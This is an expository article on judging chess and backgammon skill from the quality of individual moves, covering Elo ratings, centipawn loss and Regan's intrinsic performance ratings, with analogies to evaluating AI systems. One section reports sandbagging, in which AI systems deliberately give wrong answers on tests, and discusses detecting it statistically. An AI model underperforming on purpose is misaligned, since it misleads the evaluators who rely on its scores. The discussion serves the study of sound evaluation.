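# Estimating an Agent's True Skill from the Quality of Its Individual Decisions

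## Judging skill by results and by decisions

Ratings in competitive games are normally based on results, so a player who often beats strong opponents is rated highly. Another approach is to grade the player's decisions. Chess suits this approach well because computer programs now play far better than any person. An analyst can compare each of a player's moves with the best one available and use this to estimate the player's strength, regardless of who won. Researchers have used such estimates to compare champions from different centuries and to look for players who secretly take moves from a computer. People who test AI systems face a related problem because they must infer what a system can do from what it does on a limited set of tasks.

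### Inferring skill from results

Skill can't be observed directly. An observer sees only performances, which vary because the same player has good days and bad ones. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978), Arpad Elo, the physicist who designed the standard chess rating system, assumed that each player performs around some average level, with large departures from it rarer than small ones. The rating is an estimate of that average. Elo regarded performance in a single game as an abstraction that nobody can measure objectively, because the game yields only a win, a draw or a loss. Over many games, the scores show roughly where the average lies.

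An Elo rating means something only next to another one. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, which is the average number of points per game when a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, writes the expected score of player A against player B, with ratings R_A and R_B, as

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

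If A is rated 1950 and B is rated 1750, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to that power is about 0.316. E_A is therefore 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over 100 games, A should score about 76 points from wins and draws combined. Equal ratings give an E_A of 0.5, and a 400-point lead gives 0.91.

After an event, a player's rating changes by K(W − W_e), where W is the player's actual score, W_e is the expected score and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. Elo gave the example of the grandmaster Lajos Portisch, who entered the 1975 tournament at Wijk aan Zee with a rating of 2635. His expected scores against his fifteen opponents added up to 9.66. He scored 10.5, so with K at 10 his rating rose by 8.4 points. On this scale a strong club player is rated about 2000 and a typical grandmaster about 2500. Only a handful of people have ever passed 2800.

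The World Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), describes its rating scale as arbitrary in its regulations, and this is a real limitation because the arithmetic does not tie a given rating to a given quality of play. Regan, Macieja and Haworth note in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* that adding 1000 points to every rating would leave the order of the players unchanged. Ratings can also stop matching results. In 2015, Milvang found that scores in 53,305 tournaments did not follow FIDE's own tables, and in March 2024 FIDE compressed the lower part of the scale to correct the mismatch. This raised ratings of 1000 to 1400 and ratings of 1500 to 1700 without any improvement in the players' moves.

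Results also depend on luck. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) gives this as one reason to look beyond them, since a player who did little to earn a win can still get one when the opponent blunders. Luck averages out over many games, but slowly. According to Elo's table of reliability, a rating based on five games has a standard deviation (the typical size of its error) of about 127 points, and one based on 50 games still has a standard deviation of 40. For 50 games between equal players with no draws, the logistic formula above gives about 49.

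### Engines as judges of moves

Elo also mentioned that a panel of experts could grade every move, much as judges score boxing and gymnastics, but he expected this method to be crude. Chess engines now do the grading instead.

A chess engine is a program that searches possible continuations and values the available moves, usually in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). It searches one ply deep (a ply is a move by one side), then two, then three, and revises the values as it goes. When the search stops, the analyst can see how the move actually played ranks against the others.

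Chess engines are qualified to judge human moves because they play much better than people. *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, puts the top engines' ratings above 3600, about 800 points higher than those of the best people. By Elo's formula, an 800-point lead means an expected score of 99%. Nobody doubts that engines are stronger, but the exact gap is something of an extrapolation because people have mostly stopped playing them on equal terms. Haworth, Biswas and Regan (2015), in *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, knew of no prominent match of that kind since December 2006.

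The engine's values are still only estimates. Haworth and colleagues stress that engines are fallible, because a move's value can change as the search deepens and two engines can value the same position differently. The benchmark is infallible only in endings with few pieces, for which programmers have computed complete tables of perfect play. The same caution applies to any reference judge, meaning whatever a decision is scored against, such as an engine, an answer key, a proof checker or a stronger AI model.

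Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess International Master, argues for grading moves because they provide a larger sample than games. Regan (2012) writes in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* that a professional may consider 50 games in a year a lot, but that 50 is a small sample. If each game contains about 30 important decisions, the same year yields 1,500 graded moves. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so 30 times as many observations would cut the error by a factor of about 5.5 if each move carried as much information about skill as a whole game does.

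Regan's and Elo's figures suggest that a year of moves measures a chess player's skill about as precisely as a year of results, or perhaps a little less precisely. An intrinsic performance rating (IPR) is a rating on the Elo scale computed from the quality of a set of moves, without using the results of the games. For the tournament at Linares in 2000, Regan and colleagues computed an IPR of 2728 from 1,636 moves. The model's 95% range was 2645 to 2810, or about 83 points either way. Tests on real data suggested that such ranges were too narrow, and the corrected range was 2612 to 2843, or about 115 points either way. In Elo's table, the equivalent range for 50 results is about 80 points either way.

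Two things probably account for the lost advantage. Many positions have one obvious move that nearly everybody finds, so playing it reveals little about skill. Moves are also linked by plans, and a player who has misjudged a position may play several poor moves for a single reason. The model treats those moves as independent. IPRs from a single event are also quite noisy. Regan and colleagues rated 31 of the stronger players at the 2011 Canadian Open, using 195 to 400 moves for each. The standard deviation was 92 points for the players' ordinary ratings, 157 for their performance ratings from results, and 218 for their IPRs.

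So precision alone cannot justify judging skill by moves. Di Fatta, Haworth and Regan claimed only that an early version of the method was "in principle more accurate" than Elo ratings. The firmer advantage is that moves provide a different kind of evidence from results. An IPR needs only a record of the game and does not depend on who the opponents were or on the state of the rating pool. Regan could therefore rate the St. Petersburg tournament of 1896 at 2390, although nobody had an Elo rating until more than sixty years later.

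### Three questions and two kinds of error

Evaluators might be able to tell from graded decisions how strong a chess player or an AI system is, whether it had help, and whether it is holding back. They would estimate strength with a margin of error, and check for help or holding back by comparing the player's decisions with those expected of someone at its supposed level. The decisions should be too good for that level if the player had help and too poor if it is holding back.

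An AI system's strength is hard to estimate because testers must try to get the system to perform as well as it can, which is called capability elicitation. A language model (a program that generates text) may fail a task because the instructions were unclear or because it lacked a tool, and succeed once the tester fixes the problem. People read a low score as the absence of a capability, so if the test concerns something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, a developer may release the system because of a score that reflects only a poor test.

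Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test or in a contest. A chess player may lose games on purpose to keep a low rating and then enter a weaker section with a cash prize. An AI system may give wrong answers to questions it could get right, and researchers have induced language models to do this in experiments. The low score understates the agent's skill, and better instructions or tools may not raise it.

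Both comparisons use the z-score, the number of standard deviations by which an observed total lies above or below the model's prediction. If a player of a certain rating would choose the engine's first move half the time in a set of 200 positions, the model predicts 100 matches, with a standard deviation of about 7 from chance alone. A player with 121 matches has a z-score of about +3, which honest play at that level would reach or exceed roughly once in 740 attempts. A player with 79 matches has a z-score of about −3. The z-score measures only how unusual a performance is, so the low score could come from sandbagging or from playing with a fever.

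Any threshold on this scale produces two kinds of error. A false positive is an honest player the test flags, and a false negative is a cheat it misses. With sandbagging, a false positive is a weak system wrongly suspected of hiding its strength, and a false negative is a capable system that passes for weak. Raising the threshold to a higher z-score reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Haworth and colleagues list both risks among the drawbacks common to every method they review.

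Some positives are certain to be false because the games were played before computers existed. In 1889 Weiss played 26 moves in a row against Burille that were all equal in value to the best move of the engine Stockfish 3.0. A simple count of matches would make Weiss a suspect. When Haworth and colleagues also considered the alternative moves, the game proved unusually forcing, meaning that good moves were easy to find, and the z-score fell short of 2.75, the minimum for statistical support under the anti-cheating guidelines. The count was correct, but it lacked a sound prediction of how often an honest player would match the engine in those positions.

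### From test positions to graded games

People graded chess decisions before chess engines existed. Chess magazines long ran columns, such as "Solitaire Chess", in which readers guessed the moves of a master game, collected points that a strong player had assigned to each plausible move, and looked up their total in a table of skill levels. Regan knew of no attempt to give those tables a scientific basis, and describes the IPR as a scientific version of the same game.

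In 1982, Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec made an early systematic test of chess skill for humans and machines, consisting of 24 positions. According to Kopec Chess Services' *Test Information*, the candidate has two minutes for each position and names up to four moves in order of preference. The best move earns a full point if listed first, half a point if second, a third of a point if third and a quarter if fourth. A table converts the total into a rating. For example, 9 to 12 points correspond to 2000–2199.

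Critics objected that 24 positions could not represent all of chess, that the designers had picked them to bring out particular properties, and that the "best move" is sometimes ambiguous. In *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated*, Benn and Kopec responded by giving the test to six commercial programs. Four also had ratings from hundreds of games against other programs. The test ranked those four in an order consistent with the games, but its ratings were about 170 to 260 points higher. One possible explanation they considered is that programmers had tuned their programs to the 24 positions, which had by then been public for a decade.

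Half of the positions are tactical, requiring concrete calculation, and half are strategic. The top program, M-Chess, solved all 12 tactical positions but only 3 of the 12 strategic ones. Its total of 15 corresponds to a rating of about 2300, which doesn't reflect how much better it was at tactics than at strategy.

The next step was to grade whole games. *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* describes how in 2006 Guid and Bratko ran the program Crafty over the world championship matches and ranked the champions by how far, on average, their moves deviated from the computer's. But Crafty, searching 12 plies deep, was weaker than the champions it ranked, and *Chess Performance Benchmarking* notes that the ranking changed with the depth of search. The same paper warns that a quiet player who avoids complications tends to score better than one who seeks difficult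 positions. Haworth and colleagues later found evidence that shallow analysis may be enough to rank the champions, though not to measure how strong each of them was.

In 2011, Regan and Haworth used a stronger engine, Rybka 3, and considered the values of all the reasonable moves in a position, whereas the earlier study had used only the engine's choice and the move played. A player who finds the one good move among several bad ones has shown more skill than a player who picks one of five equally good moves, and only the full list of values distinguishes the two cases. Regan and Haworth used these lists to build a model that gives the probability of each move for a player of given skill, and calibrated it on games between opponents with almost equal ratings.

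Regan and Haworth wanted an engine far enough ahead of human players to serve as a "relatively omniscient" guide. At the search depth they could manage, which already took six to eight hours of processor time per game, they estimated Rybka's rating at about 2650 to 2700, below the leading grandmasters of the day. Engines have since become strong enough. The method uses very little that is specific to chess, since its inputs are the values of the options and which option was chosen. Regan and Haworth argued that it should therefore apply to other decisions, wherever someone can supply authoritative values that the decision-maker did not fully see.

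## Grading a single move

To grade a move, an analyst gives a chess engine the position the player faced and has it search to a fixed depth. The engine returns a list of candidate moves with their values, and the analyst looks up the move the player chose. Regan and Haworth had Rybka 3 value up to 50 moves in each position, except those more than four pawns worse than the best.

The usual grade is the centipawn loss, which is how much worse the move leaves the position than the engine's best move, in centipawns:

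centipawn loss = value of the best move − value of the move played

Both values are from the point of view of the player making the move. In an example from *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), the best move is worth +0.48 and the player chooses one worth −0.27. The loss is 0.75 of a pawn, or 75 centipawns. The best possible grade is zero because, as the chess website Lichess points out, a move can only preserve or reduce a position's value.

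Valuing every candidate move takes a lot of computing, so many analysts request only the engine's best line. If the player chose a different move, the analysts take its value from a separate search of the next position. Acher and Esnault (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, ran Stockfish this way on 270 million positions at a depth of 20 plies. Each position took about six seconds, so the analysis would have taken 50 years on one machine. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark in which language models play chess, uses the same depth and counts any forced checkmate as 1000 centipawns, since a checkmate has no natural value in pawns. The shortcut introduces a small error because the second search starts one ply later and so reaches one ply further into the game. A loss of a few centipawns may come from that difference alone.

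Other measures ignore the size of the loss. A top-move match is a move that is the engine's first choice. An equal-value match also credits a move that ties with the first choice, which is fairer when the engine must list one of several equally good moves first. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) reports both. Chess.com counts tied moves as top moves in its own score, according to Rensch in *Better Than Ratings?* A looser measure in notes from the University at Buffalo accepts any of the engine's top three moves if it is at most half a pawn worse than the best. Match counts treat a slightly worse move the same as one that loses a queen, while in an average of centipawn losses, one 500-centipawn blunder weighs as much as 50 slips of 10 centipawns.

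### The same loss in different positions

Losing 300 centipawns is a major blunder in an even position, but it hardly changes the likely result in one that is already won or lost. A plain average therefore penalises a player who is a rook ahead and takes a simple route to victory instead of a faster one. Analysts correct for this in two ways.

Regan's correction comes from how people play. Regan and colleagues found that when strong players were 0.51 to 0.60 pawns ahead, their average error was almost double their error in nearly even positions. When they were behind by the same amount, it was more than double. It would be strange if masters played only half as well whenever they were half a pawn ahead. Regan and colleagues inferred that people perceive differences in value in proportion to the advantage one side already has. They therefore shrink each small step in value by a factor of 1/(1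 + |z|), where z is the value of the position in pawns. Adding up the steps between the value of the best move, v₀, and the value of the move played, vᵢ, gives the scaled difference:

δ = ∫ dz / (1 + |z|), from vᵢ to v₀

If both values have the same sign, δ is the difference between ln(1 + |v₀|) and ln(1 + |vᵢ|). A pawn lost from an even position counts as 0.69, while a pawn lost by a player who is already three pawns behind counts as 0.22. Scaling also brings large blunders closer together. From an even position, a two-pawn blunder counts as 1.10 and a five-pawn blunder as 1.79, which suited Regan and Haworth because both may be equally likely to lose the game.

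The other correction converts values into winning chances. Lichess uses this formula, with the engine's value in centipawns:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

A 300-centipawn loss from an even position lowers Win% from 50 to 25. A player who drops from nine pawns ahead to six loses the same 300 centipawns but only about 6 points of Win%.

The conversion depends on whose games the analyst fits it to. Lichess uses games between players rated 2300, while University at Buffalo's *Value and Points Expectation* (2025) fits a similar curve to more than 100,000 positions from games between players rated about 2000. A Lichess forum post, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, notes that Stockfish's documentation equates a one-pawn advantage with a 50% chance of winning and an almost 50% chance of drawing. That is an expected score of nearly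 75%, but the Lichess formula gives 59% for the same advantage.

The two corrections also differ from each other. Regan's scale, which reflects how people perceive values, gives a small loss by a player three pawns ahead a quarter of the weight it would have in an even position. The Lichess formula, which reflects how games end, gives it about three quarters.

Labels such as "blunder" depend on how much Win% a move loses. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which tests chess commentary by language models, labels a move good if it loses up to 10 points, an inaccuracy if it loses 10 to 20, a mistake if it loses 20 to 30 and a blunder if it loses more than 30. It takes these cut-offs from Lichess, as does *LLM CHESS*, but Lichess seems to use cut-offs half as large. The forum thread *What is the difference between blunders, mistakes and inaccuracies in chess mean?*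 quotes Lichess code with cut-offs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a scale from −1 to +1, which equal 5, 10 and 15 points of Win%. With the cut-offs in that code, a blunder from an even position starts at a loss of about 168 centipawns, compared with 377 under the two papers' cut-offs.

### One move through every measure

A game in another Lichess thread, *Relative Accuracy in Chess Insights*, shows how the measures compare. On move 16, White's queen captured a pawn on h7 and attacked the black rook on g8. With the best reply, Black would have been 0.81 pawns behind, but Black moved the rook to g6 and was 2.84 pawns behind. The table compares this move with a rook move to f8 that Black played when already losing, taken from a Lichess blog post, *Blunders, mistakes, and inaccuracies*.

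| Measure | Rook to g6 | Rook to f8 |
|---|---|---|
| Value for Black, best move | −0.81 | −2.3 |
| Value for Black, move played | −2.84 | −4.6 |
| Centipawn loss | 203 | 230 |
| Top-move or equal-value match | No | No |
| Scaled difference | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Black's Win%, before and after | 42.6 to 26.0 | 30.0 to 15.5 |
| Loss in Win% | 16.6 points | 14.5 points |
| Label on Lichess | Blunder | Mistake |
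| Label with cut-offs of 10, 20 and 30 | Inaccuracy | Inaccuracy |

The move to f8 lost more centipawns, but both corrections make it the less serious error. Both Lichess labels fit cut-offs of 5, 10 and 15 points, and neither fits 10, 20 and 30. Hebbar and colleagues excluded all 60 inaccuracies among their 325 positions because they considered labels near the margin unreliable. Their rule would also have excluded this move to g6, which Lichess calls a blunder.

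Lichess also turns the loss in Win% into a move accuracy on a scale that tops out at 100:

Accuracy% = 103.1668 × exp(−0.04354 × loss in Win%) − 3.1669

The move to g6 has an accuracy of 47% and the move to f8 has 52%.

### Moves to leave out

Players memorise openings, so ten perfect moves at the start of a game may show only good preparation. Regan and Haworth skip the first eight turns. Guid and Bratko, in *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, began at move 12 when they graded the world champions. Opening theory has advanced so much that starting from the first move would have favoured recent champions, and starting later than move 12 would have discarded too much information. Acher and Esnault removed known openings using a standard encyclopedia and merged duplicate positions, which together cut their set from 380 million positions to 270 million. No such rule is exact, because a modern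 grandmaster may have prepared 20 moves or more.

Decided positions remain a problem after scaling. A player who is winning easily often prefers a safe move to the best one, and a player who is losing may choose a worse move that gives the opponent more chances to go wrong. Guid and Bratko considered both choices legitimate. They dropped a move if the values of the best move and the move played were both more than two pawns from equality, so a blunder that threw away a win usually still counted. Regan and Haworth drop repeated positions and those in which one side leads by more than three pawns. Lichess warns that long, one-sided endings can raise a player's accuracy score.

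Forced moves mainly distort counts of how often a player matches the engine's choice. If there is only one legal move, everybody matches the engine, and an analyst can delete the position. An obvious recapture is almost as automatic, but no simple rule identifies every such case. Regan's model keeps these positions and gives the obvious move a high probability, so a player gets little credit for finding it.

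The engine's first choice may also change as the search goes deeper. According to *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), values have mostly settled by about 20 plies. At shallower depths, different programs can give very different values. Guid and Bratko ran ten programs to 12 plies on a position from a 1914 game between Lasker and Capablanca, and the values ranged from +0.20 to −0.35. Two versions of the same program, Deep Shredder, differed by 0.35. Whether a move counts as a match or as a loss of 20 centipawns may therefore depend on which program the analyst used.

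Analysts can at least use the same engine, version and search depth for every player. Guid and Bratko recommend fixing the depth rather than the time because the results are then the same on any computer, and complicated positions automatically get more time.

### How difficult the position was

A player who loses an average of 15 centipawns per move in wild positions may be stronger than one who loses 10 in quiet positions, so an analyst needs to measure how difficult the positions were.

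Guid and Bratko measured a position's complexity from the engine's search. At each depth from 3 to 12 plies, they checked whether the engine's first choice had changed. If it had, they added the gap between the best and second-best values at that depth to the score. A position where the first choice changes twice, with gaps of 0.30 and 0.50, scores 0.80. If the engine only alternates between equally good moves, the gaps are zero and so is the score. The champions' average error rose with this score, which suggests that it captures something people find hard. Steinitz and Tal had the most complex positions, averaging 0.41 and 0.40, and Capablanca had the simplest at 0.28.

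*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses a simpler measure called blunder potential, which is the chance that a random legal move is a blunder. Suppose that b of the n legal moves are blunders, and that a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. The expected blunder rate is then

b / (b + c(n − b))

If 10 of 30 legal moves are blunders and c is 15, the rate is 10/310, or about 3%. If 29 are blunders, the rate is 29/44, or about 66%. The second figure may be far too high, because the only sound move in a position is often an obvious recapture.

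Regan's hazard measure is the loss in value that the model predicts for a player of a given rating. It accounts for how tempting each bad move is, but it doesn't fully capture difficulty. For players rated 2000 to 2200, Regan computed an intrinsic performance rating (IPR) of 2345 in positions with at least twice the usual hazard and 1635 in positions with at most half. If hazard fully measured difficulty, the two ratings should be about equal, because an IPR already allows for the expected loss. Regan cites a 2023 game between Niemann and Shankland as an example of difficulty that hazard misses. Hazard was low because any crisis was still far off, but Niemann had many unattractive options and lost.

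### How strong the judge must be

Guid and Bratko ranked the world chess champions by running the engine Crafty over 1,397 games. Capablanca came first, with an average loss of 0.10 pawns per move. Kramnik lost 0.11, Kasparov 0.13 and Steinitz, who came last, 0.23. Crafty's rating was about 2620 at most, and the ranking started a dispute over whether a weak judge can grade stronger players. In *Computers choose*, Guid and Bratko (2006) argued that Crafty's values needed to be accurate only on average, since small errors would cancel out over more than 37,000 positions.

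Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, replied that the method measured who played most like Crafty. By definition, Crafty would rank first, and stronger engines would rank lower the more they differed from it. Riis also gave examples of errors that might not cancel out. Against Short in 2001, Kasparov played a crushing bishop move that Crafty rated more than two pawns worse than its own choice and did not rank among its top 20 moves. If Crafty misjudges deep attacking moves more often than simple ones, its errors lower Kasparov's score much more than Capablanca's.

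Other readers had objected that Crafty was weaker than the champions, and Guid and Bratko answered them with some arithmetic, in a letter sent independently of Riis's review. Suppose that a player finds the best move with probability p, that the judge identifies it with probability q, and that each position has n inferior moves, all equally likely as mistakes. The judge credits the player when both choose the best move or when both make the same mistake, so the player's measured accuracy is

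p′ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/n

With q at 70% and n at 10, players who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time have measured accuracies of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All three measured figures are too low, but their order is correct, and the player who is exactly as accurate as the judge gains no advantage. In this model the order is correct whenever q exceeds 1/(n + 1), which is only 9% here. A weak judge shrinks the differences between players, so the analyst needs more positions to detect them.

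This answers the objection that the judge must be stronger than the players, but it assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of theirs, and Riis's examples suggest that they may not be. If the best player's positions are so deep that the judge is right in only half of them, that player's measured accuracy falls to 45.5%, below that of the player who is right 70% of the time. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* adds that programmers may have trained an engine on particular players' games, which would bring its choices closer to theirs. The same risk arises when evaluators use one AI model to grade another.

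Later tests mostly supported the ranking. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) concluded that a stronger program or a deeper search would probably not reverse the order of players whose scores differed clearly. They graded 100 random samples of 500 positions at several search depths, and Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth. When Guid and Bratko repeated the analysis with the much stronger Rybka 3, Capablanca and Kramnik still led, and Euwe and Steinitz still came last. But Kasparov moved ahead of Karpov, and Fischer did significantly better than before, so the choice of program affected some of the middle places.

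Capablanca's lead also depended partly on the simplicity of his positions. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first. A weak chess engine can therefore distinguish between players only when they differ widely in skill.

The average loss measures only how far a player's choices differ from the grading engine's, so it is not an absolute measure of strength either. Guid and Bratko gave this explanation when a reader took Kasparov's 0.13 to mean that Crafty would gain a pawn on him every eight moves. The strength of the grading engine is less of a problem today. ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* reports that Jean-Marc Alliot later used Stockfish on a supercomputer to grade 26,000 games by world champions.

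### Error rates in backgammon

Backgammon players accept average error as a measure of skill much more readily than chess players do. Their ratings normally depend on results, as in chess, but dice decide so many games that serious players often quote their error rate as well.

The judge is usually a program such as eXtreme Gammon. It estimates the equity of each option, which is the average number of points a player would win, counting double and triple wins and the doubling cube used to raise the stakes. For a close decision, the program can also play the position out many times with random dice and average the results. The player's error is the equity of the best option minus the equity of the one chosen. eXtreme Gammon averages these errors over all decisions except forced moves and obvious cube decisions, then multiplies by 500 to give a performance rating, or PR, so a player who loses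 0.010 points per decision has a PR of 5. Players generally regard a long-run PR below 5 as world class. The Backgammon Masters Awarding Body grants titles based on PR in recorded matches.

The measure probably works better in backgammon than in chess because equity is already an expected result and needs no conversion from pawns. When one side has almost won, the options have nearly equal equities, so errors shrink without any adjustment. Players also have less reason to dispute a move's grade, because setting problems for a particular opponent is a smaller part of backgammon.

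### Practical choices and the clock

In chess, the best practical move often depends on the opponent. Riis argued that no objective measure can rank the moves that keep a draw, since all are equally good against perfect play. The player wants the move most likely to provoke a mistake from this opponent. A player who needs to win in the last round may reasonably reject a safe line for a position the engine rates half a pawn lower, but this counts as a 50-centipawn error in the grade. Hebbar and colleagues note that people often have sound practical reasons to disagree with an engine about marginal moves. Regan also acknowledges that an IPR may give too little credit for the challenge a player creates.

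Centipawn loss also doesn't account for how long the player had to think. Regan estimated that quality of play falls by about 240 Elo points in games with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move, and by about 575 points with 3 minutes plus 2 seconds. Time pressure also builds within a game. In tournaments that gave players extra time after move 40, errors rose sharply as that move approached and then dropped back. Players rated 2000 to 2200 had an IPR of 2175 overall but only 1540, give or take 280, when they had three minutes or less left.

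Players in the same rating range had an IPR of 2860 on moves that took them at most 30 seconds, and 1460 on moves that took five to ten minutes. They played quickly when the right move was easy to see and slowly when they were in trouble, so thinking longer probably did not make their moves worse. The time spent on a move may therefore reveal difficulty that the engine's values miss.

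## Turning graded moves into a rating

Average centipawn loss depends on how difficult the player's positions were, so it can't serve as a rating by itself. Regan and Haworth avoided this problem with their model of move probabilities. An analyst can use it to predict moves from a rating or to estimate a rating from a set of moves.

### Predicting each move

The analyst numbers the moves from best to worst by their engine values, starting at 0, and computes the scaled difference δᵢ between the best move and move i. Two numbers describe the player. Sensitivity, s, reflects how small a difference in value the player can notice, and lower is better. Consistency, c, reflects how well the player avoids large mistakes, and higher is better. The 2011 paper combines them like this:

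yᵢ = e^(−(δᵢ/s)^c)

pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ), where p₀ + p₁ + p₂ + … = 1

Here yᵢ is the attractiveness of move i compared with the best move. It is 1 for the best move and falls towards 0 as moves get worse. A move whose scaled difference equals s has a y of 0.37 whatever c is. For worse moves, a higher c makes y smaller. The second line turns attractiveness into probability. The best move has probability p₀, and every other move has probability p₀ raised to the power 1/yᵢ. Since p₀ is below 1, a higher power means a smaller probability. A computer finds the p₀ that makes all the probabilities add to 1.

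The 2011 paper gives the unit of δ as hundredths of a pawn, but its fitted values of s make sense only if δ is in pawns. Several later papers print a compact version of the formula with a stray minus sign, which would make bad moves more likely than good ones. University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5* (2025), a set of course notes on the model, has the correct sign.

Suppose an even position has three moves, worth 0.00, −0.20 and −1.00 pawns. Their scaled differences δ are 0, ln 1.2 = 0.182 and ln 2 = 0.693. For players rated 2700, the paper's fitted values are s = 0.080 and c = 0.513. For the second move, δ/s is 2.28, and raising it to the power c gives 1.53. Then y = e^−1.53 = 0.217, and 1/y is 4.60. The same steps give 20.6 for the third move. The three probabilities must sum to 1, so p₀ + p₀^4.60 + p₀^20.6 = 1, which gives the best move a probability p₀ of 0.743. For players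 rated 2200, s is 0.120 and c is 0.478, so the exponents are 3.39 and 10.1, and p₀ is 0.691.

| Move | Value in pawns | Scaled difference | Chosen by a 2700 player | Chosen by a 2200 player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.00 | 0 | 74.3% | 69.1% |
| Second | −0.20 | 0.182 | 25.5% | 28.5% |
| Third | −1.00 | 0.693 | 0.2% | 2.4% |

The weaker player finds the best move almost as often as the stronger one but is 11 times as likely to play a move that loses a pawn. Weighting each scaled difference by its probability gives an expected loss of 0.048 for the 2700 player and 0.069 for the 2200 player. One position is weak evidence of which of them is playing, so the method needs hundreds of moves.

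A simpler formula, the softmax rule common in machine learning, would divide each y by the sum of all the y's. With the same s and c, it would give the 2700 player a 3.8% chance of playing the third move. Regan and Haworth got better results with powers, and according to notes from the University at Buffalo, the softmax version fails for chess even with c included.

### Fitting the model to known ratings

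To connect s and c to the Elo scale, Regan and Haworth collected games in which both players were rated within 10 points of 2700, 2600, 2500 and so on, with slightly wider bands at some of the lower levels. For their main period, 2006 to 2009, they found enough games down to 1600. Each set contained at least 5,000 positions, and the largest had just over 25,000.

They considered three ways of finding the best s and c for each set. One was to make the model's top-move rate and average error equal the real ones, but the predictions for second-best and third-best moves were then far off. Another was maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the moves actually played as probable as possible, but it got the top-move rate and average error badly wrong.

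They settled on a method based on percentiles. It places the moves in each position end to end along a line of length 1, best move first, giving each move a length equal to its probability. If the probabilities are right, over many positions 30% of the moves played should fall in the first 30% of the line, and the same should hold for every other percentage. A move that straddles the mark counts partly on each side. The computer searches for the values of s and c that come closest to this. Later versions of the model went back to matching the two averages, which gives two equations for two unknowns.

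The fitted values of c stayed between 0.430 and 0.545. Regan and Haworth smoothed them into a straight line that falls by about 0.007 per 100 Elo points, then fitted s again.

| Elo rating | s | c | Top-move matches, predicted and actual | Average scaled error, predicted and actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.2%, 56.3% | 0.056, 0.056 |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 52.3%, 51.8% | 0.072, 0.074 |
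| 2200 | 0.120 | 0.478 | 49.4%, 48.3% | 0.089, 0.092 |
| 1900 | 0.153 | 0.457 | 46.5%, 45.0% | 0.119, 0.125 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 44.0%, 42.9% | 0.133, 0.137 |

The model fits closely, though it slightly overestimates weaker players' accuracy. Between ratings of 1600 and 2700, the rate of top-move matches rises by only 13 percentage points, while average error falls by more than half.

### From a set of moves to an IPR

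To rate a player from a set of games, the analyst fits s and c to that player's moves alone. Many pairs of s and c describe equally strong players, so another step is needed to get a single number. The analyst takes a virtual player with the fitted s and c and computes its expected average error on a fixed reference set of positions. Regan converts this error into an IPR with a straight line:

IPR = 3571 − 15,413 × expected average error

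An expected error of 0.070, for example, gives an IPR of 2492. Regan fitted the line only to players rated 2200 to 2700. The line gives perfect play a rating of 3571, but today's engines are quoted at over 3600, so it is unreliable far above human level.

Every virtual player faces the same reference set of positions, as in a standardised exam, however quiet the real games were. The first set came from world championship events of 2005 to 2007. According to University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 4B*, the current one has 150 games by players rated from the 1000s to the 2700s, and a curve has replaced the straight line.

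### Starting from a known rating

If the player already has a rating, the analyst can skip the fitting and use the method behind tests for computer help. The software looks up the s and c typical of that rating and predicts the number of top-move matches and the total error for the positions the player faced. It then expresses the difference between the actual and predicted totals as a z-score.

The two procedures have different sources of uncertainty. A prediction from a known rating is based on training sets with hundreds of thousands of positions, and the player's own games supply only the totals to compare with it. An IPR is based entirely on the player's own moves, often just a few hundred. Suppose a player rated 2400 has an IPR of 2700, give or take 200, where the error bar covers two standard deviations. The University at Buffalo notes warn against treating this 300-point gap as a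 z-score of 3, because the error bar comes from the same small sample as the IPR and doesn't measure how much players of that rating normally vary.

A prediction from a rating also assumes a typical balance between s and c, while an IPR takes the player's own balance into account. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal tied for first at Montreal in 1979, and Regan used the engine Stockfish 11 to fit s and c for both players. Karpov, known for his positional judgment, had the better sensitivity (0.016 against 0.026), and Tal, known for his tactics, had the better consistency (0.365 against 0.307). These values of s are not comparable with those in the 2011 paper, which used a different engine. According to the University at Buffalo notes, such differences in style usually matter less than the 25-point Elo margin that testers allow.

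### A third parameter for tempting moves

With only s and c, the model always gives the best move the highest probability, even for weak players, but people fall into traps. The model also gives equally good moves equal probabilities, but players choose the one the engine lists first much more often. Regan at first corrected for this by giving each later tied move 0.58 times the probability of the one before it, so two tied moves would split their combined probability about 63 to 37.

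Both problems suggested using the engine's values from earlier in its search. In *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), Regan defines a quantity called swing, ρ, which is positive for a move whose merits emerge only late in the search and negative for a move that looks good at first and then drops. A new parameter, h for "heave", measures how strongly first appearances sway the player. In outline, the scaled difference δᵢ becomes

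δᵢ + h(ρᵢ − ρ₀)

If a move is 0.10 worse than the best move but its swing is 0.12 lower, then with h at 1 the gap becomes −0.02, and the model predicts that the player will probably choose the worse move.

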